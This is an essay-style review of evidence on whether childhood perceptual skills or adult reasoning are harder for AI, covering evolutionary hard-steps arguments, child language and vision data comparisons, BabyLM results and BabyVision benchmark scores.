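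Abilities that evolved outside the human line don't have this problem, because people could have existed without them. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless developed large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. The ancestors of crows and ravens separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools. Learning, memory and tool use evolved from simple nervous systems several times, so they apparently didn't require extraordinary luck.

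Shulman and Bostrom caution that a crow's brain may use methods that wouldn't scale up to human intelligence, just as a chess program can't be extended into a scientist. All these animals also inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, so comparing them wouldn't show whether it took luck to produce the first neurons or some obscure feature of that ancestor.

The only example of human-level intelligence is subject to the selection effect, so it is weak evidence that the last step was easy. The lack of a second example isn't strong evidence that the step was hard, either, because humans took over the role of dominant tool-user and drove their nearest relatives to extinction. Another species would have had little chance to reach human-level intelligence even if the step were easy. In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists the remaining possibilities: human intelligence may evolve fairly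 easily, it may be a hard step up from crows and chimpanzees, or the common ancestor may have had a brain plan that happened to be easy to extend.

We can narrow down the difficulty of evolving intelligence a little from when it appeared on Earth. A hard step is one that would usually take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. If intelligence requires *n* such steps in sequence, the chance of completing them all by time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. Earth has been habitable for about 4.4 billion years and has about 1.1 billion left, so intelligence appeared 80% of the way through. Among planets where intelligence appears, the share where it appears this early is 0.8ⁿ, which is 51% for three steps, 21% for seven, and practically zero for a hundred. So there can have been a few hard steps, but not hundreds.

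Shulman and Bostrom use the same model to argue that our ancestors almost certainly passed through no more than one hard step after their line split from the chimpanzees' 6 million years ago. If there were seven hard steps and the last was the arrival of human intelligence, the other six would be scattered evenly over the preceding 4.4 billion years. The chance that any of those six fell within the last 6 million years is about 0.8%.

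Moravec infers that recently evolved abilities are easy, but a selection effect weakens this inference. The economist Robin Hanson illustrates the effect with people who have an hour to pick a series of locks, where we hear only about those who succeed. Among the successes, a lock that would normally take a million years takes about as long as one that would normally take ten hours. How quickly a hard step happened is therefore very weak evidence of how hard it was.

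The two arguments also concern different kinds of difficulty. Perception and movement may have needed a very large number of improvements, each easy for selection to find, while the human step may have needed one rare change. An engineering team would make steady progress on the first through a long, expensive programme, but would have to wait for an idea to achieve the second. Convergent evolution suggests that crow-like abilities did not need rare luck, but Moravec could still argue that they take a great deal of work.

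All of this reasoning treats people as a random sample from the observers who exist, which philosophers call the self-sampling assumption. Under the rival self-indication assumption, one's own existence is also evidence for theories under which many observers exist. Intelligence then almost certainly isn't extremely hard to evolve, regardless of the fossil evidence. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence, and the dispute remains open.

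### Whether the human step was the hard one

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue in *Darwin's mistake* that one important ability, reasoning about relations between relations, evolved only in the human line. For example, a preschool child can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although the two pairs look nothing alike. They accept that many animals remember particular events, track social rank and learn flexible rules about what they perceive.

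Some animals seem to pass tests of this ability, but Penn and colleagues argue that they use a simpler method. In one experiment, two baboons and two people saw a display of 16 icons, either all alike or all different, and had to choose another display with the same relation among its icons. Both species learned to do this with new icons. When the researchers reduced the sample to two icons, the people did almost as well as before. The baboons still succeeded when the two icons were the same but fell to chance when they differed.

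Penn and colleagues suggest that the baboons failed because they were judging how varied a display was. Information theorists measure variety as entropy, which is 4 bits for 16 different icons, 1 bit for two different icons and 0 for any number of identical ones. A baboon that goes by entropy will easily tell 4 bits from 0 but may confuse 1 with 0. The people treated a display as "different" if any of its icons differed. Two baboons is a tiny sample, but pigeons also do much better on related tasks with 16 items than with two.

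Penn and colleagues then argue that the human ability was hard to evolve. Holyoak and a colleague had built LISA, a computer model that reasons by analogy, by adding a second system of representation to a simpler neural network. The main difficulty was keeping a role, such as "the one who loves", separate from whoever fills it. Penn and colleagues infer that such an ability is unlikely to have come from a bigger brain alone. That inference depends heavily on what neural networks could do in 2008. Large language models now answer complex questions about long texts without a built-in symbol system like LISA's. Whether they handle relations as people do is open to dispute, but the difficulty of building LISA is no longer a good guide to what larger networks can learn.

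Commentators in the same journal issue disputed how sharp the gap is and where it comes from. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) argues that the gap looks sharp because all our close relatives are extinct, and that it is premature to reduce it to one trait. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggested that animals might reason better about relations if they had the early experiences that children have. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted*, asked whether the difference comes from external symbols such as words. If it does, a machine trained on human writing would get much of the human advantage without having to reproduce any new brain mechanism.

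Evidence from anatomy mostly favours continuity between human and other primate brains. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel describes a method of counting brain cells by dissolving the tissue and counting the nuclei. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times larger, because the neurons are larger too, whereas a primate brain with ten times as many is only 10 or 11 times larger. The human brain, with 86 billion neurons, fits the primate rule. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* confirms this for further measurements and finds the human brain remarkable only for its total number of neurons. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes the human brain's size mainly to rapid foetal growth that continues into infancy, through changes in how a few regulators work.

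Penn and colleagues expected the crucial difference to lie in the prefrontal cortex. *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (Neuroscience News, 2016) reports that Herculano-Houzel and others later counted the neurons there and found that humans don't have disproportionately many. This rules out an explanation based on the number of prefrontal neurons being disproportionate, but not the one Penn and colleagues proposed, which concerns how groups of neurons fire in synchrony. Counting cells can't show what they compute, just as counting transistors can't show which program a computer is running. The scaling evidence does make it more plausible that the human step was mostly an increase in size, which would be encouraging for attempts to reach human reasoning with larger networks.

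Even if Penn and colleagues are right, their argument gives the late view only limited support. They hold that children begin to reason about relations when they are two to five years old. The hard human step would then be an ability children have before they start school, and before the years of training it takes to become a researcher.

### Whether reasoning comes apart from the older machinery

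Narayanan objects that Moravec and Erdil both treat reasoning as a separate skill, which they must do to argue that it is easy because it is recent. Moravec himself wrote that reasoning is "effective only because it is supported by" much older sensorimotor knowledge. Narayanan suggests that there may be no abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without that support. If so, reasoning is no easier than the oldest ability it depends on, and when it evolved is irrelevant to its difficulty.

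He supports this with the history of reasoning programs. Moravec had praised systems like STRIPS, which planned how to stack blocks by manipulating symbols. Such programs did well in closed domains like chess, where someone can write down all the rules, but failed on real problems, where reasoning needs common sense. Narayanan says that the other examples in AI as Normal Technology, such as IBM's Watson, failed in the same way when used outside the narrow settings of their demonstrations. He adds that reasoning good enough to replace experts in law or scientific research remains unsolved.

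The history is good evidence against concluding from chess or STRIPS that reasoning in general is easy. It is weaker evidence that reasoning needs a body or an animal's senses. Programmers gave STRIPS its few facts by hand, whereas a language model learns a great deal of everyday knowledge from text, including descriptions of what people see and do. The older machinery may have been necessary to produce that knowledge but not to learn it from text. Narayanan also offers explanations unrelated to evolution. A chess program gets immediate and accurate feedback on millions of games, but no one can grade millions of legal arguments that way, and medical reasoning can't go far beyond what is already known in medicine.

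These explanations predict different patterns of failure in AI systems. If a system could do original, open-ended research but still couldn't predict how a stack of dishes will fall, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan's suggestion that the skills are inseparable, and would support Moravec's ranking. If systems instead keep failing at research because they make mistakes about objects or people that a five-year-old wouldn't, then the recent evolution of abstract thought has misled forecasters. If they fail mainly where nobody can check the answer, the cause is probably missing feedback, and the skill's evolutionary age matters little.

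## Estimating difficulty from how children learn

Infants learn to see and grasp within about two years, either because those skills are simple or because infants are exceptionally good learners. Evolution's timetable can't show which explanation is right, but comparing how much experience children and machines need to learn the same skill may help. Researchers call a learner more sample-efficient if it needs less experience to reach a given level of skill. Children seem to learn language and how objects behave from far less data than AI models do. Some researchers conclude that models lack something every child has, and that finding it is the hardest remaining step.

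That conclusion needs an extra assumption, because a learner that uses data inefficiently can still become very good with enough data. Poor sample efficiency is mainly an obstacle where data are scarce. Data on touch are scarce, and so are data on multi-year research projects, since few people have recorded one from start to finish. The same weakness could therefore limit machines in both early-childhood and adult-level skills.

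### Words heard by age four

Wellesley College's *AI Learning Efficiency*, a post by the parent of a four-year-old and a baby, calculates an upper limit on the words a child hears by age four:

100 words a minute × 60 minutes × 12 hours × 365 days × 4 years = 105,120,000 words

The post calls this estimate "ludicrously high", because nobody talks to a child nonstop for twelve hours a day, and says the true figure is at least ten times lower. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models via Implicit Structure* (2023) cites an estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year, or 8 to 28 million by age four.

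TeamDay's interview summary, *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough*, puts the training data for a competitive language model at about 30 trillion tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, averaging about three-quarters of an English word, so this is roughly 22 trillion words.

| Estimate of words heard by age four | Words | How many times more the model reads |
| --- | --- | --- |
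| 2 million a year | 8 million | About 2.8 million |
| 7 million a year | 28 million | About 800,000 |
| Upper limit | 105 million | About 210,000 |

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives a smaller gap of three or four orders of magnitude, probably because it describes a competition held in 2023, when training sets were smaller.

The comparison is unfair to the models in one respect, because they learn dozens of languages, several programming languages and a good deal of law and medicine, while the child learns to speak at a four-year-old's level. A fairer test would train a model on about as many words as a child hears and compare their grammar, as the BabyLM competition has tried to do.

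### What a four-year-old has seen

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, counts what children see as well as what they hear. He has founded a company to build world models. He defines a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action (Brown University, 2026). A machine with a good world model could plan by predicting the results of different actions before choosing one. LeCun thinks that learning such a model requires images, video and other sensory data that text can't replace.

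His latest figures, as TeamDay reports them, assume that a child's eyes send the brain 2 million bytes a second over about 15,000 waking hours:

2,000,000 bytes × 3,600 seconds × 15,000 hours ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes

The 30 trillion tokens of text also come to about 10¹⁴ bytes. A person would need about 400,000 years to read it, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. That headline overstates the result, because on these figures the child and the model have taken in about the same amount of data. In early 2024 LeCun claimed that the child had taken in 50 times as much, but at the time he assumed that the eyes deliver ten times as many bytes a second and that the model's training set was smaller.

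The main objection is that visual data are highly redundant. A child who stares at a kitchen for ten minutes receives over a billion bytes by LeCun's count, but almost every moment repeats the one before. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) gave a network one video frame and a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later. That tenth removed about 90% of the network's error in predicting unseen parts of the second frame. The eye also compresses its signal. Estimates of what the optic nerve carries range from about 1 to 10 megabits a second, while LeCun assumes 16. But text compresses well too, so a fair comparison would shrink both totals.

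LeCun's answer, in TeamDay's summary, is that redundancy makes learning possible. He is right that a learner can find patterns only in data that partly repeat, and can learn nothing from random noise. But that doesn't mean the ten-thousandth view of the same table is as informative as the first. Bytes are a poor unit for comparing how much a learner can get from a sentence about gravity and from a second of video of a falling spoon.

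A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* adds that a fair comparison would include blind and deafblind people and count the images current models train on as well as their text.

The two calculations suggest different obstacles. If words are the right measure, models learn very inefficiently. If LeCun is right to count vision, a child's total is large, and models lack a way to learn from video what children learn by watching. His position is close to the early view.

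### Learning from experience or from people

Richard Sutton objects to the kind of data language models learn from, however much of it there is. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview, he told Dwarkesh Patel that these models learn from examples of what a person did in some situation, whereas animals learn from experience, by doing things and seeing what happens. He defines experience as a lifelong stream of sensations, actions and rewards. In his view, knowledge consists of predictions about this stream, which the learner can check against what happens next and correct. He argues that a language model can't do this in conversation, because it has no goal that makes one reply better than another and an unexpected answer from the user doesn't change it.

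Sutton also denied that infants learn by imitation, arguing that they wave their hands and move their eyes, and that nobody can show them which muscles to use. He regards school as an exception that a theory of learning should ignore, since squirrels learn about the world without it. He said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence, with language as a "small veneer" on top.

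This sounds like the early view and resembles Zador's proposal to build a mouse first, but Sutton is interested in how a squirrel learns rather than in its ability to climb trees. He also makes an exception for mathematics, where a system can have a clear goal (find the proof) and doesn't need to discover facts about the physical world. On his view, machines could therefore become excellent mathematicians while remaining poor at anything people have to learn by trying it.

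Sutton's claim about imitation goes further than the developmental evidence supports. Psychologists dispute whether newborns imitate, but toddlers plainly copy what adults do with objects, and preschoolers often copy even the pointless steps. Patel cited anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of Arctic seal hunting, which takes so many steps that no one could work them out alone, so young hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted the example but called such copying a small addition to trial and error.

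In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel replied that imitation can give a system a starting point for learning from experience. Training by reward works only if the learner sometimes succeeds. A network with random settings would practically never prove an Olympiad theorem, but one that has learned from human text occasionally will, and rewards can then strengthen whatever worked. Models have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad this way. Patel also compared two programs that play Go. AlphaGo started from records of human games, while its successor AlphaZero started without them and became stronger. Both could beat any human, so the human games weren't necessary, but learning from them didn't prevent AlphaGo from surpassing human players.

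Patel seems right that imitation is a workable start. Go is a favourable case for Sutton, because a computer can play millions of games against itself, and nobody can run a chemistry laboratory or a kitchen that fast. But Patel concedes much of Sutton's complaint about efficiency. If the only reward is a pass or fail at the end of a task, the system gets at most one bit of information from that reward, even if the task ran to tens of thousands of tokens. Animals learn much more from what they observe along the way. Patel expects that if language models reach general AI first, they will build successors much closer to what Sutton has in mind.

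### Karpathy's ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, responded to the same interview in an October 2025 essay, *Animals vs Ghosts*. He objected that animals don't learn from scratch as Sutton's ideal learner would, because evolution supplies much of their ability in advance, as Zador had also argued. Engineers can't rerun evolution, and Karpathy sees training on internet text as a crude but practical substitute. He calls the result a ghost rather than an animal, because it is a statistical distillation of what people have written. He left open whether further training will make ghosts more like animals or whether they will stay as different from animals as aeroplanes are from birds.

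If Karpathy is right, neither the order in which children acquire abilities nor its reverse would be a good guide to how hard those abilities are for machines. A language model starts with what people write about, which includes a lot of calculus and very little on how to shift your grip when a cup starts to slip. However, the training he treats as a substitute for evolution is also what requires so much data, so the contrast with children doesn't explain why a person who already has the benefits of evolution learns new things so quickly.

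### Sutskever on skills too new for evolution

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, took up that question on Patel's podcast in November 2025. He accepted that evolution may explain why people learn old skills such as seeing, hearing and moving so quickly. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours of practice, but their vision was probably good enough for driving at age five.

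Mathematics and coding are too recent for evolution to explain how well people learn them, yet people learn them from far fewer examples than models use and then perform them more reliably. Sutskever infers that people may have a better general method of learning. He compares today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A second student practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well, and most people would expect the second student to have the better career.

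This argument supports the learning view because it removes the explanation that works only for old skills. If one general method lets a toddler learn to stack cups and a student learn calculus, the real obstacle for machines is the lack of that method, and without it they would struggle with both kinds of skill wherever data are scarce. If engineers found the method, early-childhood and adult-level abilities should both improve soon afterwards, so a forecaster who accepts the argument shouldn't treat the dates when machines reach each level as independent.

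But a new skill can depend on abilities that evolved much earlier. Spelke thinks children build arithmetic on inborn systems for number, and programmers may likewise rely on much older abilities to follow a sequence of events or keep track of what is inside what. Evolution might then partly explain fast learning even in programming. The student with 100 hours of practice also had perhaps twenty years of other learning before the first lesson. A fairer comparison would count the examples a fully trained model needs to learn a new programming language, and a model can sometimes learn a good deal from a manual placed in its prompt. Still, neither objection fully explains Sutskever's observation that models which do very well on difficult tests also make mistakes a competent beginner wouldn't.

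### Language models with a child's ration of words

BabyLM is a yearly competition, started in 2023, to train the best language model on a limited number of words. The main division, Strict, allows 100 million words, and Strict-Small allows 10 million. A child who hears 2 to 7 million words a year would take roughly 14 to 50 years to hear 100 million words and one to five years to hear 10 million. The organisers' 100-million-word collection includes 29 million words of recorded talk with children, along with children's stories, film subtitles, adult conversation and simple encyclopedia articles. Entrants may also choose their own texts.

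The standard grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the best models from several years of this research. The best of them, GPT-BERT, scored 81% when trained on 10 million words and 86% when trained on 100 million. Individual people score about 90%. By about age five, after hearing some 50 million words, children process grammar much as adults do.

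So ten times as much text added only five percentage points, and most of the learning had happened within the first 10 million words. GPT-BERT comes close to learning language from millions of words with the same basic architecture as large language models, so the Wellesley post goes too far in claiming that their approach is fundamentally incompatible with doing so. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* reports that the winners of the first round also beat Llama 2, a model trained on about two trillion tokens, on the competition's own evaluation.

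The small models do much worse on the rarer constructions that linguists care about most. Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too few examples of these constructions to learn them without inborn knowledge of grammar. A model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of them, and it did hardly better than chance at forming questions, even when trained on 50 million words. Bazin and colleagues conclude that these experiments haven't refuted Chomsky, but that the failures don't prove him right either. The competition's organisers argue in Wilcox (2025) that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, but not yet in a way that resembles how a child learns.

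The training also gives the models help that children don't get. A model may read its texts many times, whereas a child hears each sentence once. In 2025 the organisers capped total exposure at ten times the size of the collection, which still lets a Strict model read a billion words. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) explains that each rereading counts towards this cap. GPT-BERT achieved its record scores after training on a mixture that was only about 10% speech to children. The mixture also included Cosmopedia, a set of textbook-like passages written by a much larger language model.

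Using texts that resemble what children hear makes surprisingly little difference. Models trained on 4.3 million words of talk with children got the same BLiMP score as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Arranging the texts from simple to complex hasn't helped consistently either. Bazin and colleagues infer that children and these models learn in different ways. Children may have a better learning procedure, or they may use information that a transcript leaves out, such as who is speaking and what that person is pointing at.

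The third round, in November 2025, drew 32 models. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no entry in the Strict division beat GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, which served as the baseline. Some models matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama on grammar, but scores on a test of everyday knowledge stayed below 60%, where guessing gives 50%. A few million words seem to teach a model most of English grammar but very little about the world, whereas a four-year-old knows a lot about both.

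That round also added a division closer to Sutton's idea, in which a small model could write its own text and get feedback from a larger one. The winning model continued stories, and Llama scored each continuation for coherence, readability and creativity. This approach generally worked less well than training only on human text. The result is a weak test of Sutton's position, since a grade from another language model is hardly experience of the world, but it fits Patel's claim that imitation is the better way to begin.

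Large models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their internal settings. Charpentier and colleagues had hoped to test the small models this way but found that the models couldn't do it reliably. They cite earlier work in which the mechanism behind this ability appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Even the lower figure is about 1.9 billion words, or roughly 19 times the Strict collection. Models apparently acquire this fast way of learning only after training on more words than a person encounters in childhood.

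The fourth round of BabyLM is under way. It adds a division for English, Dutch and Chinese (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

### Vision models trained on a child's view

Aw and colleagues trained a vision model, the Zero-shot World Model, on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 children aged about five months to five years. The video amounts to roughly three months of waking life. The model receives one complete frame and a random 10% of the patches from a frame up to 0.45 seconds later, and predicts the rest of the later frame. The first frame shows what things look like and the patches show how they have moved, so the model has to learn about motion to predict well.

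The model receives no labelled examples of objects or depth. To find where an object ends, the researchers pretend that one small patch of it has moved and have the model predict the next frame. Whatever moves with the patch in the predicted frame is probably part of the same object. To judge depth, they treat the views from two side-by-side cameras as successive frames. Near things shift more between the two views than distant ones.

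The model was over 90% accurate at judging which of two points was further away. It found objects about as well as some systems trained on large sets of human-labelled images, though not as well as the best one. It also scored near 100% on most parts of a physics test in which a hand pushes, lifts or pulls away objects. Aw and colleagues got similar results on most tasks using only 132 hours of video from a single child. That is less than 1% of the viewing time in LeCun's calculation, which suggests that these particular skills require far less visual experience than a count of bytes implies.

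V-JEPA 2, a system of the kind LeCun favours, predicts an abstract description of the missing video and ignores the details of individual pixels. It too came close to 100% on the physics test after training on a large collection of internet video, but a version trained on the children's recordings fell well short. The amount of data a skill takes therefore depends heavily on the method, and a better method can remove much of an apparent gap. If this continues, a child's visual skills may need less new data than the early view suggests.

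The physics test is lenient, though. The model sees where the hand ends up, and its prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the true outcome than the starting picture was. Each prediction covers a fraction of a second, so the test can't show whether the model expects a hidden toy to keep existing. The model learned to predict from children's experience, but the researchers designed the procedures that use its predictions to extract objects and depth. They compare these procedures to circuits that evolution might have built into the brain.

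The skills emerged at different points in training. Performance on depth reached 80% of its eventual improvement after about 5% of training, on physics after 9%, and on finding objects only after 70%. Aw and colleagues warn that this order partly reflects how hard each benchmark is and how it is scored, so it is not a reliable ranking of how difficult the skills are.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined vision with language in *BabyVLM-V2*. They started with 478 hours of head-camera video from three infants aged 6 to 32 months and kept 138 hours in which the picture matched what someone was saying. They trained a model of about 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on these clips, then trained it further on examples of most of the test tasks. The ten tasks adapt assessments that the US National Institutes of Health released in 2025 for children up to three and a half years old. The table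 gives accuracy in per cent.

| | Overall | Counting up to 12 objects | Matching a word to a picture | Which natural scene has more? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults | 93.0 | 99.1 | 91.8 | 96.4 |
| GPT-5 | 87.6 | 69.1 | 95.0 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4o | 74.6 | 39.0 | 93.7 | 79.3 |
| Model trained on infants' video | 63.9 | 47.3 | 32.4 | 60.5 |
| Guessing | 31.8 | 8.3 | 25.0 | 50.0 |

Wang and colleagues stress that their small model beat GPT-4o at counting and at judging which of two pictures has more. It won the second task only on artificial pictures, where it scored 99.7%, and was well behind on natural scenes. It also scored near chance on two tasks it hadn't been trained on, even though they closely resembled ones it had. A toddler who can point to the right one of four pictures doesn't need new lessons to choose between two. On video from adults' cameras, the model's accuracy fell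 from 55.2% to 41.1%, though the 55.2% comes from a different calculation than the higher starting figure in the paper's table.

The model's weakest result in the table is on vocabulary, which toddlers pick up quickly. This doesn't prove that the model learns less efficiently than a toddler, because its 138 hours of training data are a tiny share of what a toddler has seen and heard. Wang and colleagues have begun testing children on the same tasks but expect the testing to take a couple of years. NeurIPS's *The BabyVLM Workshop* (2026) announces that a workshop at the 2026 conference will launch a competition on this kind of training.

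### Progress on continual learning

Continual learning means learning during use and keeping what is learned, with no separate training phase. Patel thinks every mammal can do this and language models can't. When he raised the contrast, Sutton agreed that it was another example of Moravec's paradox. Continual learning is difficult partly because a neural network tends to lose old skills when it trains on new material. Developers usually avoid this by shuffling all the data together and training on it repeatedly, which a child can't do.

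Aw and colleagues tested whether their vision model needed this. They trained it in a single pass through one child's 132 hours of video, in order of the child's age from 9 to 30 months. They shuffled clips only within windows of five minutes, thirty minutes or a day. The day-long window loosely imitates how sleep may reorganise memories. The model did about as well as when it trained on the same clips in random order. This is progress for 2026 because it shows a network can learn some useful skills from one child's experience in the order it happened.

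This result is narrow, however. The child saw much the same rooms and people throughout, so later recordings were unlikely to make the model forget what it had learned from earlier ones. Training also ended before testing began. The experiment shows that the model can learn from an ordered stream, which is part of continual learning, but the model never had to learn a new skill while in use and keep its old ones.

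Patel suggested in 2025 that developers might get language models most of the way to continual learning without a new architecture. Models already adapt to new information within a single prompt, and he imagined letting a model decide when to train itself on what it had just seen. Researchers had told him that the simplest version, training on everything the model observes, doesn't work well. Longer prompts and saved notes can imitate continual learning for a while, so a demonstration should rule them out. Someone could teach a system an unfamiliar job over a month, remove its notes, and test it on both the new job and its old skills. If it passed with about as much practice as a new employee needs, continual learning could no longer be the learning view's main example of what machines lack.

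## Testing models on what young children see and understand

Training a small network on a child's recordings shows how much a learner can get from limited experience. Commercial models have had far more data than any child, so a forecaster also needs to know whether they can now do what young children do. Researchers try to measure this by adapting tests from developmental psychology, most of which use pictures, video or short stories because the models can't reach or crawl.

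### How to build a developmental test for a model

A researcher picks an ability that children acquire at a known age, such as following a line by eye or expecting a hidden toy to stay where it is, and designs test items that require as little language as possible. A multimodal model, which takes images as well as text, has read so much that it may answer a question about a picture of a cat from what people have written about cats. A good item therefore shows something nobody has described, such as a particular tangle of lines. The researcher gives the same items to children of several ages, to adults, and finally to the model.

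Human scores set a target for models and also help in judging the test itself. If adults average 95%, some of the items are probably ambiguous or badly marked, so a model's last few errors may not reflect a lack of ability. If three-year-olds average 40%, most of the items are too hard for three-year-olds, even if the test's name suggests otherwise.

### BabyVision

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) followed this plan for eyesight in *Baby Vision*. They consulted textbooks for children under 12 and standardised tests of visual development, then drew up 22 types of item in four groups: telling similar shapes apart, following lines and paths, understanding three-dimensional structures, and continuing visual patterns. They chose four or five example pictures for each type and searched the internet for similar ones, which gave them about 4,000 candidates. They discarded pictures that contained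 a lot of text or required cultural knowledge. Annotators wrote a question, an answer and a worked solution for each suitable picture, and the item was included only if two experts independently agreed on the answer.

The finished test, BabyVision, has 388 items. About a third are multiple choice, and the rest need a short answer, such as a number, so guessing adds little to a model's score.

Sixteen adults with at least a bachelor's degree took the whole test and averaged 94.1%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came second with 34.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 14.2%. Each model's score is an average over three runs at its highest reasoning setting, so the low scores weren't caused by limiting the models' reasoning effort.

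The comparison with children was only a pilot. Twenty children at each of ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, all from one school, had a 45-minute class period to answer 20 of the items. Most models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 points below the six-year-olds.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on four of the worst types of item and two of the better ones.

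| Type of item | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count the blocks in a 3D pile | 100 | 20.5 | 15.9 |
| Find the identical figures | 80.0 | 14.7 | 8.8 |
| Follow lines from one end to the other | 89.5 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Solve a maze | 95.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| Work out the rule behind a pattern | 100 | 67.9 | 67.9 |
| Observe how lines run through crossings | 100 | 83.3 | 55.6 |

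Each type has about 18 items on average, so one more right answer can raise a score by nearly six points, and the exact order of the types means little. The models generally did better when they could state a rule in words (for example, that each figure makes a quarter turn) and worse when they had to keep track of an exact shape or position. Gemini's 83.3% in the last row doesn't fit this pattern very well, though most other models scored close to zero there.

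Chen and colleagues blame what they call a verbalization bottleneck. They think the models turn a picture into something like a description before reasoning about it, and so lose details that are hard to put into words. In one item, three winding lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. A person would trace each line with a finger. Gemini instead wrote out directions for the cup's line, down the left side, along the bottom and up to the green bin. But it had switched lines at a crossing, and the cup's line ends at the blue bin. It also matched the apple core to the wrong bin.

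To test whether practice helps, Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, for about three days on 1,400 new items of the same general kinds. Its score on BabyVision rose from 13.1% to 17.9%. It improved most at completing flat patterns, from 23.3% to 45.0%, but its average for following lines and paths fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. They suspect that this training works mainly by encouraging longer and better organised reasoning in words, which does little for skills that are hard to put into words, such as following a line. They concluded that progress may require new architectures that keep visual information intact while the model reasons.

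One small model and 1,400 items are a thin basis for that conclusion, and later results have made it look less likely.

### BabyVision scores since January 2026

Developers now report BabyVision scores both with and without letting the model write and run code while it works on the picture. The percentages below come from developers' own descriptions of their models, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* and the page that Alibaba's Qwen team published with Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen labels its second figure "With CI", which presumably means with a code interpreter.

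| Model | Without code | With code | Who reported it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 38.4 | Moonshot AI |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.5 | 40.5 | Moonshot AI |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.8 | 68.5 | Moonshot AI |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.7 | 80.2 | Moonshot AI |
| Gemini | 51.6 | 68.3 | Moonshot AI |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9 | not given | Qwen |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7 | 70.4 | Qwen |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7 | 85.6 | Qwen |

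The two 27B models make the most informative comparison because both have 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Qwen released the first on 22 April 2026 and the second on 14 August, and the second more than doubled the first's score without code. Qwen describes the newer generation as built on the architecture of Qwen3.5, which came out in February, so most of the gain probably came from training. Chen and colleagues expected roughly the opposite. The newer model still scores 28 points below the adults.

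When the model can use code, its gap to the adults shrinks to less than nine points. A program can enlarge one corner of a picture, compare two shapes pixel by pixel, or treat a maze as a grid and search it for a route, none of which children do. A forecaster who only cares whether a system can get answers from pictures on a screen can reasonably use the scores with code, but one who wants to know whether the model sees as a child does should use the scores without it. The difference between the scores shows that programming, an adult-level skill, can substitute for an early-childhood one. This works when the picture stays still and there is time to write a program, but it would help a robot much less if a cup were slipping out of its hand.

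The models' scores also don't follow their ranking on adult-level tests. Qwen reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 40.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, and Qwen3.8-27B scored 30.8%. But on BabyVision without code, it reports that Opus scored only 12.6%, compared with 65.7% for Qwen3.8-27B.

These figures are open to question because they come from the developers themselves, and some describe competitors' models. Employees of both Moonshot and Alibaba also helped write the BabyVision paper. The older figures without code do seem to hold up. Moonshot and Qwen got 14.8% and 12.6% for the same Claude model. Wizwand's leaderboard, *Multimodal Perception on BabyVision*, lists a February 2026 result of 33.3% for Kimi K2.5, about three points below Moonshot's figure. Qwen3.8-27B's much higher scores come from Qwen's own tests, but the model is free to download,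 so anyone with suitable hardware can repeat them.

Leaderboards can make the scores harder to interpret. In June 2026, LLM Stats' *BabyVision* leaderboard ranked Kimi K2.6 first of four models with 68.5%, without mentioning that the model had used code. Qwen3.5-27B came second with 44.6%, which is higher than the 39.8% Kimi scored without code. LLM Stats marked all four results as self-reported and none as verified.

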